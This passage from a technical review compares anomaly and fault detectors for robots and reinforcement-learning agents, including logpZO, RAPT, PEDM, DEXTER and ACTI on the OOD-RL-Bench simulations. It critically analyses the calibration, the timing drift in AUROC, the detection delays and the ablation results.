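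A second version of the method compares upper and lower bounds on the cost. It can declare a setting safe, with a limit on how often it does so wrongly, or return "unknown". This guarantee is stronger than that of conformal calibration, but the detector can meet it by returning "unknown" for most mild changes. With both versions, the robot must also fail several times before the detector can raise an alarm. That is acceptable if a failure means a dropped mug, but not if the robot is a drone flying over a crowd. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead, which would require a model that is still accurate in the changed environment.

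### Density scores on two-armed robots

Xu and colleagues try to raise the alarm during the run, using only successful runs for training and calibration. Their best score, logpZO, is a density score. A network learns to transform normal observations into standard Gaussian noise, and the score is the squared length of the resulting vector, which should be unusually large for an unfamiliar observation. The threshold at each point in the run is the average clean score at that point plus a margin set by the largest deviations in the calibration runs.

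In the hardware tests, a person pulled the towel away during folding, the towel started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or the robot had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. Across 12 comparisons, covering two accuracy measures in each of six test conditions, logpZO was best in 7 and clustering of the training observations was best in 1. Xu and colleagues left out ensembles because of the computation they require and because an earlier study had found that random network distillation worked better with less computation. That method trains one network to copy a fixed random network on normal data and uses the copying error as the score. It was among the top three in 8 of the 12 comparisons but never the best.

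The best score in each condition reached an average balanced accuracy of about 74%, where 50% is chance. This average overstates how well any single score would do, because the best score differs between conditions and an operator would have to choose one in advance. Some conditions also had few failures. In one test of the green towel, only 2 of 20 runs failed, so the measured detection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

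Calibration was the bigger problem. When the threshold was set using only runs under normal conditions, most methods became less accurate with the crumpled or green towel, and in some cases they flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues got better results by recalibrating on successful runs from the changed setting, but nobody has such runs for an unforeseen fault. They also used only 12 to 23 runs to set the width of the margin, although the target false-alarm rate was 5%. With 12 runs, even setting the margin to the largest deviation only guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1/13, or 7.7%.

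Ward and colleagues tested logpZO again, on a robot that plugs in cables in a data centre while a technician controls it from more than 7,000 miles away. The typical failure is a dropped cable. Their own model, which has a memory of recent steps, predicts the next camera images in compressed form. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each value, so it is a PNN. They compared two scores from this model with several baselines, aiming to accept 85% of clean runs.

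| Score | Clean runs accepted | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted standard deviation | 88% | 95% |
| Density score (logpZO) | 87% | 91% |
| Prediction error | 88% | 88% |
| Distance to nearest normal example | 81% | 55% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 81% | 46% |
| Distance to nearest cluster | 67% | 34% |
| Smoothness of the motion | 65% | 25% |
| Random numbers | 55% | 26% |

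With only nine failed runs, each one accounts for 11 percentage points, so the 4-point lead over the density score is about a third of one run. The percentages are averages over 32 random splits of the same 14 clean runs into calibration and test sets, and this averaging adds no new runs. The top three scores are therefore practically tied, but their lead over the other baselines is probably real.

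Haider and colleagues found that prediction error worked far better than predicted variance, but in Ward and colleagues' tests the variance did at least as well. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can be right by chance even on unfamiliar input, but the kind of failure may matter more in explaining the difference. Their uncertainty score was lowest when the robot held no cable, and it rose during attempts to grab one, including aborted attempts that didn't count as failures. The score may therefore partly measure how risky the current phase of the task is. That is useful to an operator, but it doesn't show that predicted variance can detect changed physics.

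The results for the random score show a problem with the calibration. Conformal calibration works with any score, so a detector using random numbers should also have accepted about 85% of clean runs. With seven calibration runs and an uncorrected percentile, the expected rate is still at least 75%, but the detector accepted only 55%. Ward and colleagues attribute such gaps to the small number of clean runs, but averaging over random divisions should have removed most of that effect.

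### A humanoid trained by reinforcement learning

Munn and colleagues' detector, RAPT, checks a Unitree G1 humanoid robot 50 times per second. It is also a PNN with a memory. For most tasks it compresses and reconstructs the robot's sensor readings, but for walking at a commanded speed it predicts them from the previous readings and action. It scores each reading by its negative log-likelihood. RAPT raises an alarm if any reading's score is more than five standard deviations above that reading's highest score on clean data, or if the average score over all readings is more than three standard deviations above its own highest value on clean data.

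Munn and colleagues chose this rule over conformal calibration because they need very few false alarms. In simulation, they set the false-alarm rate at 0.5% of episodes, which a conformal threshold can guarantee only with at least 199 clean runs. On the real robot, they calibrated with three one-minute runs. If the threshold were the highest score in those three minutes, and all clean minutes were exchangeable, a clean ten-minute run would exceed it with probability 10/13, or 77%. The extra margin lowers this probability, but no theorem specifies by how much.

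The simulated comparison covered four tasks and 15 kinds of fault. All detectors in the table also used the same check for readings outside their normal range.

| Detector | AUROC | Faults detected at 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT | 0.92 | 72% |
| LSTM-VAE, a recurrent autoencoder | 0.77 | 38% |
| Isolation forest | 0.69 | 34% |
| Deep SVDD, distance from the centre of normal data | 0.67 | 34% |
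| PatchAD, a time-series detector | 0.73 | 16% |

Without the range check, the isolation forest detected only 18% of faults, so a simple test of minimum and maximum values accounted for almost half of its detections. RAPT detected 75% without the check, slightly more than with it. Scoring each reading separately instead of averaging improved detection by 14.3%, more than any other design choice. Using the likelihood, which takes the predicted variances into account, added 10.3%. The gain from separate scoring suggests that DEXTER and DEEDEE, which average over coordinates, might detect local faults better if they used the maximum.

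The 63 anomalous runs on hardware included pushes, collisions, extra loads, motor failures, delays and sensor noise. RAPT detected 89% of them, or about 56, and had fewer false positives than the baselines, which Munn and colleagues ran afterwards on the same recordings. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be roughly 79% to 95%. The false-alarm rate is much less certain because there were only 15 clean runs. A detector with no false alarms in 15 runs could still have a true rate of up to 22% per run. The clean runs lasted between one and ten minutes, and half of the longer ones took place the day after calibration, which is a sensible way to test whether the threshold lasts.

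## Eight detectors on one simulated lander

A simulator can repeat exactly the same run with and without a fault, which a physical robot can't do. Mittag and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark, OOD-RL-Bench, around such pairs of runs. The open-source Python package fits several detectors to the same clean recordings and tests them on the same faults. To demonstrate it, Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander.

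The lander's state consists of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt, the rate of rotation, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. At every step the policy fires the main, left or right engine, or none. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy, which reached an average return of about 230, and used it for every run. Runs last up to 500 steps, and each fault starts at step 166. The detectors learned from 30 fault-free runs and were tested on 20 runs for each fault.

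### Edited recordings and live faults

Five of the nine faults are edits to finished recordings, and the other four act on the simulator during the flight.

| Fault | Type | Effect from step 166 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | edit | every reading gets random noise |
| Feature dropout | edit | readings fall to zero at random moments |
| Correlation break | edit | the values of some coordinates trade places in time |
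| Regime switch | edit | all readings shift and vary more widely |
| Observation delay | edit | each reading comes from up to 10 steps earlier |
| Stuck actuator | live | the engines often repeat an old action |
| Dynamics scaling | live | every change of state grows by a constant factor |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | live | the same scaling, but only when the policy fires the main engine |
| Gradual drift | live | the scaling builds up over 200 steps |

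The type matters because a live fault changes what the policy does next. If an engine sticks, the lander veers off course, the policy tries to correct, and the lander reaches states it otherwise never would. An edited recording would lack those states, and its motion would not match the recorded actions.

Editing the recordings is a simpler way to simulate sensor faults, but it leaves out the policy's reaction. The policy in these recordings chose its actions from the true readings, so the lander flew normally and only its log is wrong. With a real delayed sensor, the policy would steer by old readings and the lander might start to sway, which would give a detector more signs of the fault to detect. The results for the five edited faults therefore apply better to corrupted logs than to a lander with a broken sensor.

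### Scores that rise without a fault

If scores change during normal runs, comparing them from before and after a fault starts can mislead, as it did in PEDM's original tests. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* explains that a learned model's errors depend on the phase of the episode and typically rise later, particularly near ground contact.

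Suppose a clean run has six steps with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a fault begins after the second step but has no effect. The last four scores all exceed the first two, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.0.

The null baseline measures how large this error is:

1. Run the policy without any fault.
2. Label all steps from 166 onwards as anomalous, although nothing has changed.
3. Compute the AUROC of the detector's scores against these false labels.

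A detector without drift should get about 0.5. The Lyapunov detector, described below, got 0.812 and PEDM 0.675. Kernel density estimation got 0.376, so its scores fall during a normal flight, possibly because the late states are the most common in the training data.

One could correct for drift by subtracting the null AUROC from the raw one and adding 0.5. But this penalises good detectors, since a perfect detector with PEDM's drift would get only $1 - 0.675 + 0.5 = 0.825$. Mittag and colleagues report this correction only as a diagnostic. For their main results they use a matched-time comparison:

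1. Record a clean run and a faulty run with the same random seed. For an edited fault, the faulty run is a corrupted copy of the clean one.
2. Score both runs with the same detector.
3. Take the scores from step 166 onwards in the faulty run as the anomalous cases, and the scores from the same steps of the clean run as the normal cases.
4. Compute the AUROC for each pair of runs and average over the 20 pairs.

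In the six-step example, both sets now contain 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be for a fault with no effect. If the fault adds 0.5 to each score, the anomalous set becomes 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Each faulty score is higher than the clean score at the same step, yet the AUROC is only 0.625, because it also compares early faulty scores with late clean ones. With matched times, drift alone no longer raises the AUROC, but it can still hide a small effect.

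For live faults, the comparison controls for time but not for the state of the lander. At step 300, for example, the clean lander may be on the ground while the faulty one is still in the air. A detector can then score well by flagging the unusual flight path long after the fault began. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such consequences because the fault causes them.

Averaged over the nine faults, PEDM's AUROC falls from 0.935 with the within-run comparison to 0.874 with the matched-time one. The Lyapunov detector falls from 0.901 to 0.539, which is close to chance. It looks for a past situation similar to the present one and measures how fast the two diverge:

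$$z_t = \operatorname*{mean}_{1 \le h \le H}\, \log\frac{d_h+\epsilon}{d_0+\epsilon}.$$

Here $d_0$ is the distance between a short window of the current run and its nearest neighbour in the clean data, $d_h$ is the distance between them $h$ steps later, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the two windows start 0.1 apart and the distance grows to 0.2 and then 0.4, the score for $H = 2$ is $(\log 2 + \log 4)/2$, or about 1.04. A lander at rest has many almost identical neighbours, so the starting distance is tiny and even a slight movement gives a large ratio. This might explain why the scores rise late in a clean run. Judged by the 0.901 alone, the method would look like a strong detector.

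Research on time series found a similar problem earlier. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that many anomalies in datasets from Yahoo and NASA lie near the end of the recording, often because the system failed and recording stopped. A rule that always flags the last point therefore has an excellent chance of being right. *PaAno* (2026) still lists anomalies that occur only at the end as a structural flaw of common datasets. The problem is harder to notice in RL because a detector can exploit the timing of the fault without receiving the time as an input.

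### PEDM ranks first, narrowly

The table shows averages over the nine faults, except for the null AUROC, which comes from clean runs.

| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | Null AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Detection delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.675 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.642 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.376 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.669 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
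| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.457 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.661 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.812 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.637 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

PEDM, which scores the error of sampled next-state predictions, has the highest AUROC, 3.5 points above the detector that uses time-series features. The two are practically tied on AUPRC, at 0.851 and 0.847. The time-series features are simple statistics of recent readings, such as each coordinate's mean, spread and step-to-step changes. The detector that uses them has no model of the physics and doesn't receive the action.

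The 15-point gap between PEDM and ensemble disagreement supports the earlier argument that a detector should use the observed outcome. Haider and colleagues found a similar gap, but their variance score included the predicted noise. The disagreement score here excludes it, so the comparison is cleaner, although the two detectors may not use identical networks.

CUSUM ranks last, which is surprising for a method designed to detect sustained changes. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control. Its two-sided form keeps one running total for readings above their normal mean and another for readings below it.

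This works for a machine that should hold a constant value. But a lander's height starts above its average and ends below it in every normal flight. If the height stays one standard deviation above average for 100 steps, and the allowance is half a standard deviation per step, the total reaches 50 without any fault. The benchmark's version lets old deviations decay, but evidently not enough to prevent this.

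### Different faults, different winners

The next table shows the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault, with its other results.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Detection delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| Feature dropout | time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
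| Regime switch | kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45.3 |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297.3 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334.0 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326.1 |

Four of the five edited faults are almost trivially easy to detect, while no AUROC on a live fault exceeds 0.927. On the four faults where PEDM is best, it averages 0.782, compared with 0.680 for the time-series features. On the other five, the published averages imply 0.947 for PEDM and 0.966 for the time-series features. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of faults, and a benchmark with fewer changes to the dynamics could put the time-series features ahead of PEDM.

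The 2026 follow-up reversed the ranking, with the time-series features reaching 0.913 and PEDM 0.885. It trained ten policies on LunarLander and used only noise, dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator for its main comparison. It also used other severities, so the mix of faults may not be the only reason for the reversal.

Kernel density detected the stuck actuator best, although it does not use actions. The fault soon pushes the lander into rare states, which a density score can detect. PEDM receives the action that the policy commanded, not the one the engines carried out, so it can detect this fault only through a prediction error. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading the result as a diagnosis of the actuator. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps, kernel density would also flag half of all clean steps.

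### Why two faults are hard

When observations are delayed, the readings and the changes between them remain ordinary, so density scores and window statistics perform near chance. If the delay is eight steps, the log pairs the action from step 300 with a movement caused by the action from step 292. When the policy chose the same action at both steps, the recorded transition is normal.

Action-conditioned dynamics has a similar gap, because the scaling applies only when the main engine fires. The benchmark still labels every step after 166 as anomalous. Suppose that the fault affects a fraction $q$ of these steps, that a perfect detector gives them higher scores than any clean step, and that the remaining steps look normal. The AUROC is then

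$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}.$$

If the main engine fires in 27% of the steps, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.635, almost the same as PEDM's 0.636. Mittag and colleagues don't report how often the engine fired after the fault began, so it is unclear how much the detectors and the labels each contribute to the low scores. Once the fault takes effect, it also alters later states, which raises the highest possible score. Reporting AUROC separately for the steps on which the scaling acted would still be useful. The follow-up excluded this fault from LunarLander because its trigger occurred on less than 20% or more than 80% of clean steps for at least one policy.

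### First in the ranking, last to raise an alarm

PEDM has the highest AUROC but also the longest average delay, 271.9 of a possible 334 steps. Runs without an alarm count as 334, so PEDM often raised no alarm before the end. With action-conditioned dynamics, it raised none before the last step in any of the 20 runs. The average for dynamics scaling, 297.3, could mean that it missed the fault in 17 runs and took about 89 steps in the other three. Even for the fault it detected fastest, the average delay was 115 steps.

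The cause is PEDM's threshold, which is the highest score in the clean validation data, whereas most of the other detectors use a high percentile of their clean scores. Because PEDM's scores drift upwards, that maximum probably comes from a difficult moment late in a flight. Suppose the clean score is 1 in the air and 5 at touchdown, and a fault doubles every score. In the air, the faulty score of 2 is higher than the clean score of 1 at the same step, so the matched-time comparison counts it as a success. But the alarm threshold is 5, so the alarm doesn't go off until the lander nears the ground.

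An operator has no matched clean run to compare with the current one, so a high matched-time AUROC doesn't necessarily mean an early alarm. A lower threshold raises the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms. In the follow-up, with thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean scores, PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps, though on a different mix of faults and environments. Such a threshold flags about 25 steps in a clean run of 500.

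The short detection delays of other detectors need the same caution. When observations were delayed, the time-series features raised the first alarm after 72.6 steps on average, compared with 322.8 for PEDM. But their AUROC was only 0.533, and random alarms on about 1.4% of steps would have been just as fast. CUSUM was the fastest detector for action-conditioned dynamics, at 145.9 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470. Both detectors' alarms probably had little to do with the faults.

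Dynamics scaling is a more convincing case for the simpler detector. The time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899, slightly below PEDM's 0.927, but raised the alarm after 26.9 steps instead of 297.3. The published delays come from different threshold rules, so they don't show whether the method or its threshold made detection faster. That would require comparing both detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

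### One policy and mostly one severity

Mittag and colleagues also varied the strength of dynamics scaling for PEDM. At severity $\sigma$, the fault multiplies each change of state by $1 + 1.5\sigma$.

| Severity | Each change multiplied by | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 0.287 |
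| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The last row matches the main result in every metric, so the main test apparently used a severity of 0.8, which more than doubles every movement. A 15% change, perhaps closer to early wear in a real machine, is much harder to detect. The sweep covers one detector and one fault, so it doesn't show whether PEDM would still outperform the time-series features at low severity.

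Mittag and colleagues describe the experiment as a demonstration of the benchmark, not a comprehensive comparison of detectors, and they name the single environment and single policy as limitations. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the 20 runs per fault, so the intervals reflect variation between flights but not between policies. A different policy could change the results even with the same detectors. If it fired the main engine less often, for example, the action-conditioned fault would affect fewer steps and every detector would have less evidence of it.

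## A capacity-matched test across six simulated environments

OOD-RL-Bench tested only one policy in one environment, so it could not show whether its ranking would hold elsewhere. A follow-up by Mittag and colleagues, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compares fifteen detectors in six environments with ten policies each. It also introduces a new detector, ACTI, which had the highest average AUROC. However, a simpler version of ACTI without its central idea did just as well, and ACTI's lead over PEDM probably comes mostly from averaging scores over time.

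### A forward and a reverse model

A large prediction error may mean that the physics has changed, or that the transition was always hard to predict, as when a lander's leg touches the ground. ACTI tries to separate these cases with two networks trained on clean runs. The forward model predicts the change of state from the current state and action, and the reverse model predicts the step back from the next state and the same action. If touchdown is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel when ACTI compares the two models.

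The idea comes from physics, where fluctuation theorems compare the probability of a sequence of events with that of the reverse sequence. Mittag and colleagues don't claim that ACTI measures entropy production.

Each network outputs a single prediction, and ACTI fits one Gaussian to each network's errors on clean data. The expected size of an error is therefore the same in every state, unlike in a PNN. With $q_f$ and $q_r$ as the resulting forward and reverse densities, the contrast at step $t$ is

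$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

ACTI then compares the contrast with its mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ at the same timestep of clean runs, and averages the result over the latest 20 steps:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\max(\sigma(t),\, 10^{-6})}, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19} z_{t-j}.$$

In the first 19 steps of a run, it averages over the steps so far.

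Suppose a block should slide 1.0 but slides 1.4, so the forward error is 0.4. The reverse model starts from the block's unusual final position and predicts a step back of 1.2, so its error is 0.2. If both Gaussians have a variance of 0.04, the log-densities are −2 and −0.5, each plus the same constant, so the contrast is −1.5. If clean runs have a mean contrast of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at this timestep, $z_t$ is 3.

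For normally distributed contrasts, the average clean value of $z_t$ is about 0.8. After 19 such values, a single value of 3 raises the smoothed score only to 0.91. If the fault keeps producing values of 3, the score rises by 0.11 per step and passes a threshold of 1.2 on the fourth step.

Smoothing causes this delay, but it makes weak, lasting faults much easier to detect. If a fault shifts the contrast by one standard deviation, a single $z_t$ separates faulty from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.64, while the average of 20 independent values has an AUROC of about 0.95. The gain is smaller when successive values are correlated, as they usually are.

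Calibrating scores at each timestep solves a problem that the matched-time comparison does not. In the six-step example from the previous section, the faulty scores were 0.5 above the clean ones at each step, but the upward drift limited the AUROC to 0.625. Subtracting the clean mean at each step leaves 0 for every clean score and 0.5 for every faulty one, which raises the AUROC to 1.

This calibration only makes sense if runs start from a common point and develop at a similar pace. If the lander touches down at step 200 in some clean runs and at step 260 in others, the clean profile mixes flight with rest. A robot that works all day may have no natural starting point from which to count steps. Calibration didn't remove all the drift even in the benchmark. On clean runs with an invented onset, scores from ACTI, PEDM and six other detectors still separated early from late steps.

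### Ten policies and faults of controlled strength

The environments are LunarLander, Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. In Acrobot the agent swings up a two-link arm. HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid are simulated bodies with 17, 27 and 45 state coordinates. For Breakout, a fixed random projection turns the images into the same 128 numbers for every detector.

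Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment and kept all of them, regardless of performance. For each policy, they used 30 clean runs to fit the detectors, 20 to estimate the calibration profile, 20 to set the alarm thresholds and 20 for the matched-time comparison. The confidence intervals treat each policy as one observation, because runs of the same policy share its behaviour and the detectors fitted to its data. Using multiple policies corrects a weakness of the earlier benchmark, which had only one.

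Four of the fifteen detectors are the team's own: ACTI, a state-only version of ACTI, a Mahalanobis score for unusual state-action pairs, and a combination of this score with ACTI. The other eleven are DEXTER, DEXTER+C, a single deterministic forward model, and the eight detectors from the earlier benchmark. The team chose three comparisons as the main tests before seeing any detector results. These compare ACTI with the state-only version, with a forward-only version called ACTI-Forward, and with PEDM.

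They also chose the strength of each fault without looking at detector scores, because keeping only the strengths at which a new method does well can make almost any method look better than its rivals. They ran a pilot policy with each fault at many settings and measured only how much the data changed. For a sensor fault, this could be the typical distance between the faulty and clean states. They then picked five levels for each fault, at roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect it could produce in that environment.

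Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 15 failed this procedure. Some had too few distinct levels or made the simulator numerically unstable. Observation delay failed in four environments because its effect shrank as the delay grew. In the running tasks, this may be because the gait repeats, so a reading from one full stride ago looks much like the current one.

Only four faults qualified in all six environments: Gaussian noise, feature dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator. The original plan required at least six such faults, but the team lowered the minimum to four after this screening and before running any detector. Three of the four are edits to recorded observations, so the main ranking mostly tests how well detectors catch corrupted readings. It leaves out dynamics scaling and gradual drift, two of the faults on which PEDM ranked first in the earlier benchmark.

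### The retests of PEDM and DEXTER

The table shows matched-time AUROC, averaged over the four faults and five levels, for six of the fifteen detectors.

| Detector | Lunar­Lander | Acrobot | Half­Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Breakout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.958 |
| PEDM | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.805 | 0.917 |
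| Single forward model | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.951 | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.821 | 0.911 |
| DEXTER | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.838 | 0.905 |
| Time-series features | 0.913 | 0.698 | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.879 | 0.898 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.808 | 0.864 |

PEDM has the highest average of the eleven detectors that the team did not design, but the single forward model is only 0.006 behind. It is an ordinary network that predicts the next state and uses the size of its error as the score. It has about 7,500 parameters to PEDM's 130,000, and it matches or slightly beats PEDM on LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout. In October 2025, Aljaafari and colleagues still called PEDM the state of the art.

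PEDM's extra components do help on the three simulated bodies. On HalfCheetah, for example, PEDM scores 0.969 and the single model scores 0.951. Ensemble disagreement scores well below even the single model, so checking one prediction against the outcome was more useful than comparing several predictions with each other.

The detectors differ most on weak faults. At the lowest level, the AUROC is 0.923 for ACTI, 0.827 for PEDM, 0.809 for the single forward model and 0.780 for DEXTER. At the highest levels, ACTI leads the others by only 0.01 to 0.02, and DEXTER reaches 0.962.

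This differs from the 2024 results of Nasvytis and colleagues, in which DEXTER outperformed PEDM on most minor disturbances and often did no better on severe ones. In the retest, DEXTER improves as faults get stronger, as a working detector should, and does worse than PEDM on the weakest ones. This lends some support to the suspicion that timing within the episode inflated DEXTER's 2024 scores for minor disturbances. It doesn't prove this, because a low level of sensor noise is a different fault from a 1% change in body mass.

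### A control without the reverse model

ACTI differs from the other detectors in its calibration and smoothing as well as in its contrast between forward and reverse models, so a high rank alone isn't evidence that the contrast is useful. ACTI-Forward isolates the contrast by dropping the reverse model and using $-\log q_f$ in place of $i_t$, while keeping the same network design, training, calibration and smoothing. Capacity is matched per network, so ACTI, which has two networks, has twice as many parameters in total as ACTI-Forward.

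The table gives ACTI's result minus that of the other detector. Higher is better for AUROC and AUPRC, and lower is better for FPR and delay. The p-values are corrected for three comparisons.

| Measure | Minus state-only version | Minus ACTI-Forward | Minus PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | +0.010 (p < 0.001) | −0.002 (p = 0.42) | +0.041 (p < 0.001) |
| AUPRC | +0.010 (p < 0.001) | −0.004 (p = 0.008) | +0.040 (p < 0.001) |
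| FPR at 95% TPR | −0.022 (p < 0.001) | +0.006 (p = 0.29) | −0.092 (p < 0.001) |
| Detection delay (steps) | −6.4 (p < 0.001) | +2.2 (p < 0.001) | −1.4 (p = 0.60) |

The reverse model brought no measurable benefit. ACTI-Forward had a better AUPRC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, and the differences in AUROC and FPR were not significant. Mittag and colleagues accept this result, although it counts against their own idea, and recommend ACTI-Forward. They write that without this control they would have credited the wrong part of the method.

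They also point out that a p-value of 0.42 does not establish that the two detectors are equally good. To claim equivalence, they would have had to choose in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible. The 95% interval for the AUROC difference runs from −0.004 to +0.001, so the two would be equivalent with a margin of 0.005 but not with one of 0.002. The interval also makes an average benefit of more than about 0.001 unlikely for these faults. However, AUROC was already close to 1 for the stronger faults, so the contrast could not have improved it much there.

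Mittag and colleagues offer two explanations. Calibration may already remove the shared difficulty that the contrast was meant to cancel. The two models may also make similar errors, because they learn from the same transitions with the same action labels.

Similar errors could even be harmful. Suppose a block normally slides 1.0 from any starting point, and a fault makes it slide 1.5. The forward model's prediction is off by 0.5. The reverse model predicts a step back of 1.0, so it is also off by 0.5. If both Gaussians have the same variance, the contrast is zero, and the comparison cancels the evidence of the fault. ACTI can detect such a fault only if its two models respond differently to the unusual positions.

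A further test on Breakout also counts against the original idea. The contrast had an AUROC of 0.491 and its negative 0.548, so neither was much better than chance as a warning. Distance from the clean profile in either direction reached an AUROC of 0.922. Unusual transitions differed from what is typical at that point in a run, but they were not consistently more or less reversible than normal ones.

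### Most of the gain came from smoothing

Mittag and colleagues also measured what each of the other components adds.

| Change | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Calibrate at each timestep instead of once for all | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Give the models the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Add the score for unusual states and actions | −0.001 | +4.7 |

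The first two rows apply only to the middle fault level, where smoothing raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969. The last two rows are averages over all five levels.

Actions added little, probably because the policies were almost deterministic. If a policy nearly always takes the same action in a given state, a state-only model can learn the usual outcome without seeing the action. An early pilot with one policy and a comparison within each run had shown an apparent benefit of 0.09. Matching the timesteps and replicating over ten policies reduced it to 0.010.

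Smoothing may explain most of ACTI's lead over PEDM. The lead averages 0.041 across the five levels, falling from 0.096 at the weakest to 0.01 or 0.02 at the strongest. If it shrinks steadily in between, it is at most about 0.045 at the middle level, where smoothing alone contributes 0.040. Without smoothing, ACTI would then perform roughly as well as PEDM at that level.

The single forward model appears to use the same network as ACTI-Forward, since ACTI's two networks together have exactly twice as many parameters. The single model's AUROC is 0.911, while ACTI-Forward's is about 0.960, based on the published difference. The extra 0.049 most likely comes from how ACTI-Forward processes the errors, by fitting a Gaussian, calibrating and smoothing.

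PEDM received neither calibration at each timestep nor smoothing, and testing it with both is the most important missing control. GalilAI's comparison had a similar gap, because its baseline never received the data from GalilAI's own experiments. Calibrating and smoothing PEDM's existing scores from the clean and faulty runs would require no new training. If PEDM then matched ACTI-Forward, a user could choose between them based only on how much compute each needs.

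ACTI takes a median of 1.7 microseconds to score a transition and PEDM takes 222, partly because PEDM draws many samples from five networks. Both are fast enough for a robot that acts 50 times per second, which leaves 20,000 microseconds between actions. The difference matters more on small onboard processors or when one computer monitors many robots. These timings come from scoring whole recordings at once, which usually takes less time per transition than scoring each transition as it arrives.

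### A much shorter delay for PEDM

PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps with a threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, compared with 271.9 in the earlier benchmark. The environments, faults, severities and policies also differed, so comparing the two averages doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

A rough check of the published numbers shows that the choice of faults and environments can't explain the whole improvement. The 12.5 steps are an equally weighted average over six environments, and delays can't be negative, so PEDM's average delay on LunarLander was at most 75 steps. In the earlier benchmark, Mittag and colleagues measured at least 115 steps on LunarLander for every fault, including the four in the follow-up. The looser threshold most likely explains the remaining improvement, particularly as the follow-up included weaker faults.

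The shorter delay came with many false alarms. Random alarms on 5% of steps, the rate this threshold allows, would detect any fault after about 20 steps on average. ACTI (11.1 steps), the single forward model (11.8) and PEDM (12.5) were faster than that, but not by a wide margin. Ensemble disagreement (27.1) and DEXTER (46.4) were slower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to detectors whose alarms come in runs.

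DEXTER+C had a detection delay of 131.8 steps, but its threshold was much stricter. The threshold was set from the highest running total in each clean run, which limits the share of runs with a false alarm, while the other thresholds limited only the share of steps with one. The delays therefore don't show that accumulating DEXTER's scores makes it slower.

### Faults outside the main ranking

Fifteen combinations of fault and environment qualified individually, but the main averages exclude them because their faults didn't qualify in all six environments. The table shows eight of them, all with changed dynamics or delayed observations.

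| Environment and fault | ACTI | PEDM | Single forward model | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, dynamics scaling | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| LunarLander, gradual drift | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| LunarLander, observation delay | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Acrobot, dynamics scaling | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Acrobot, action-conditioned dynamics | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
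| Breakout, gradual drift | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Breakout, observation delay | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
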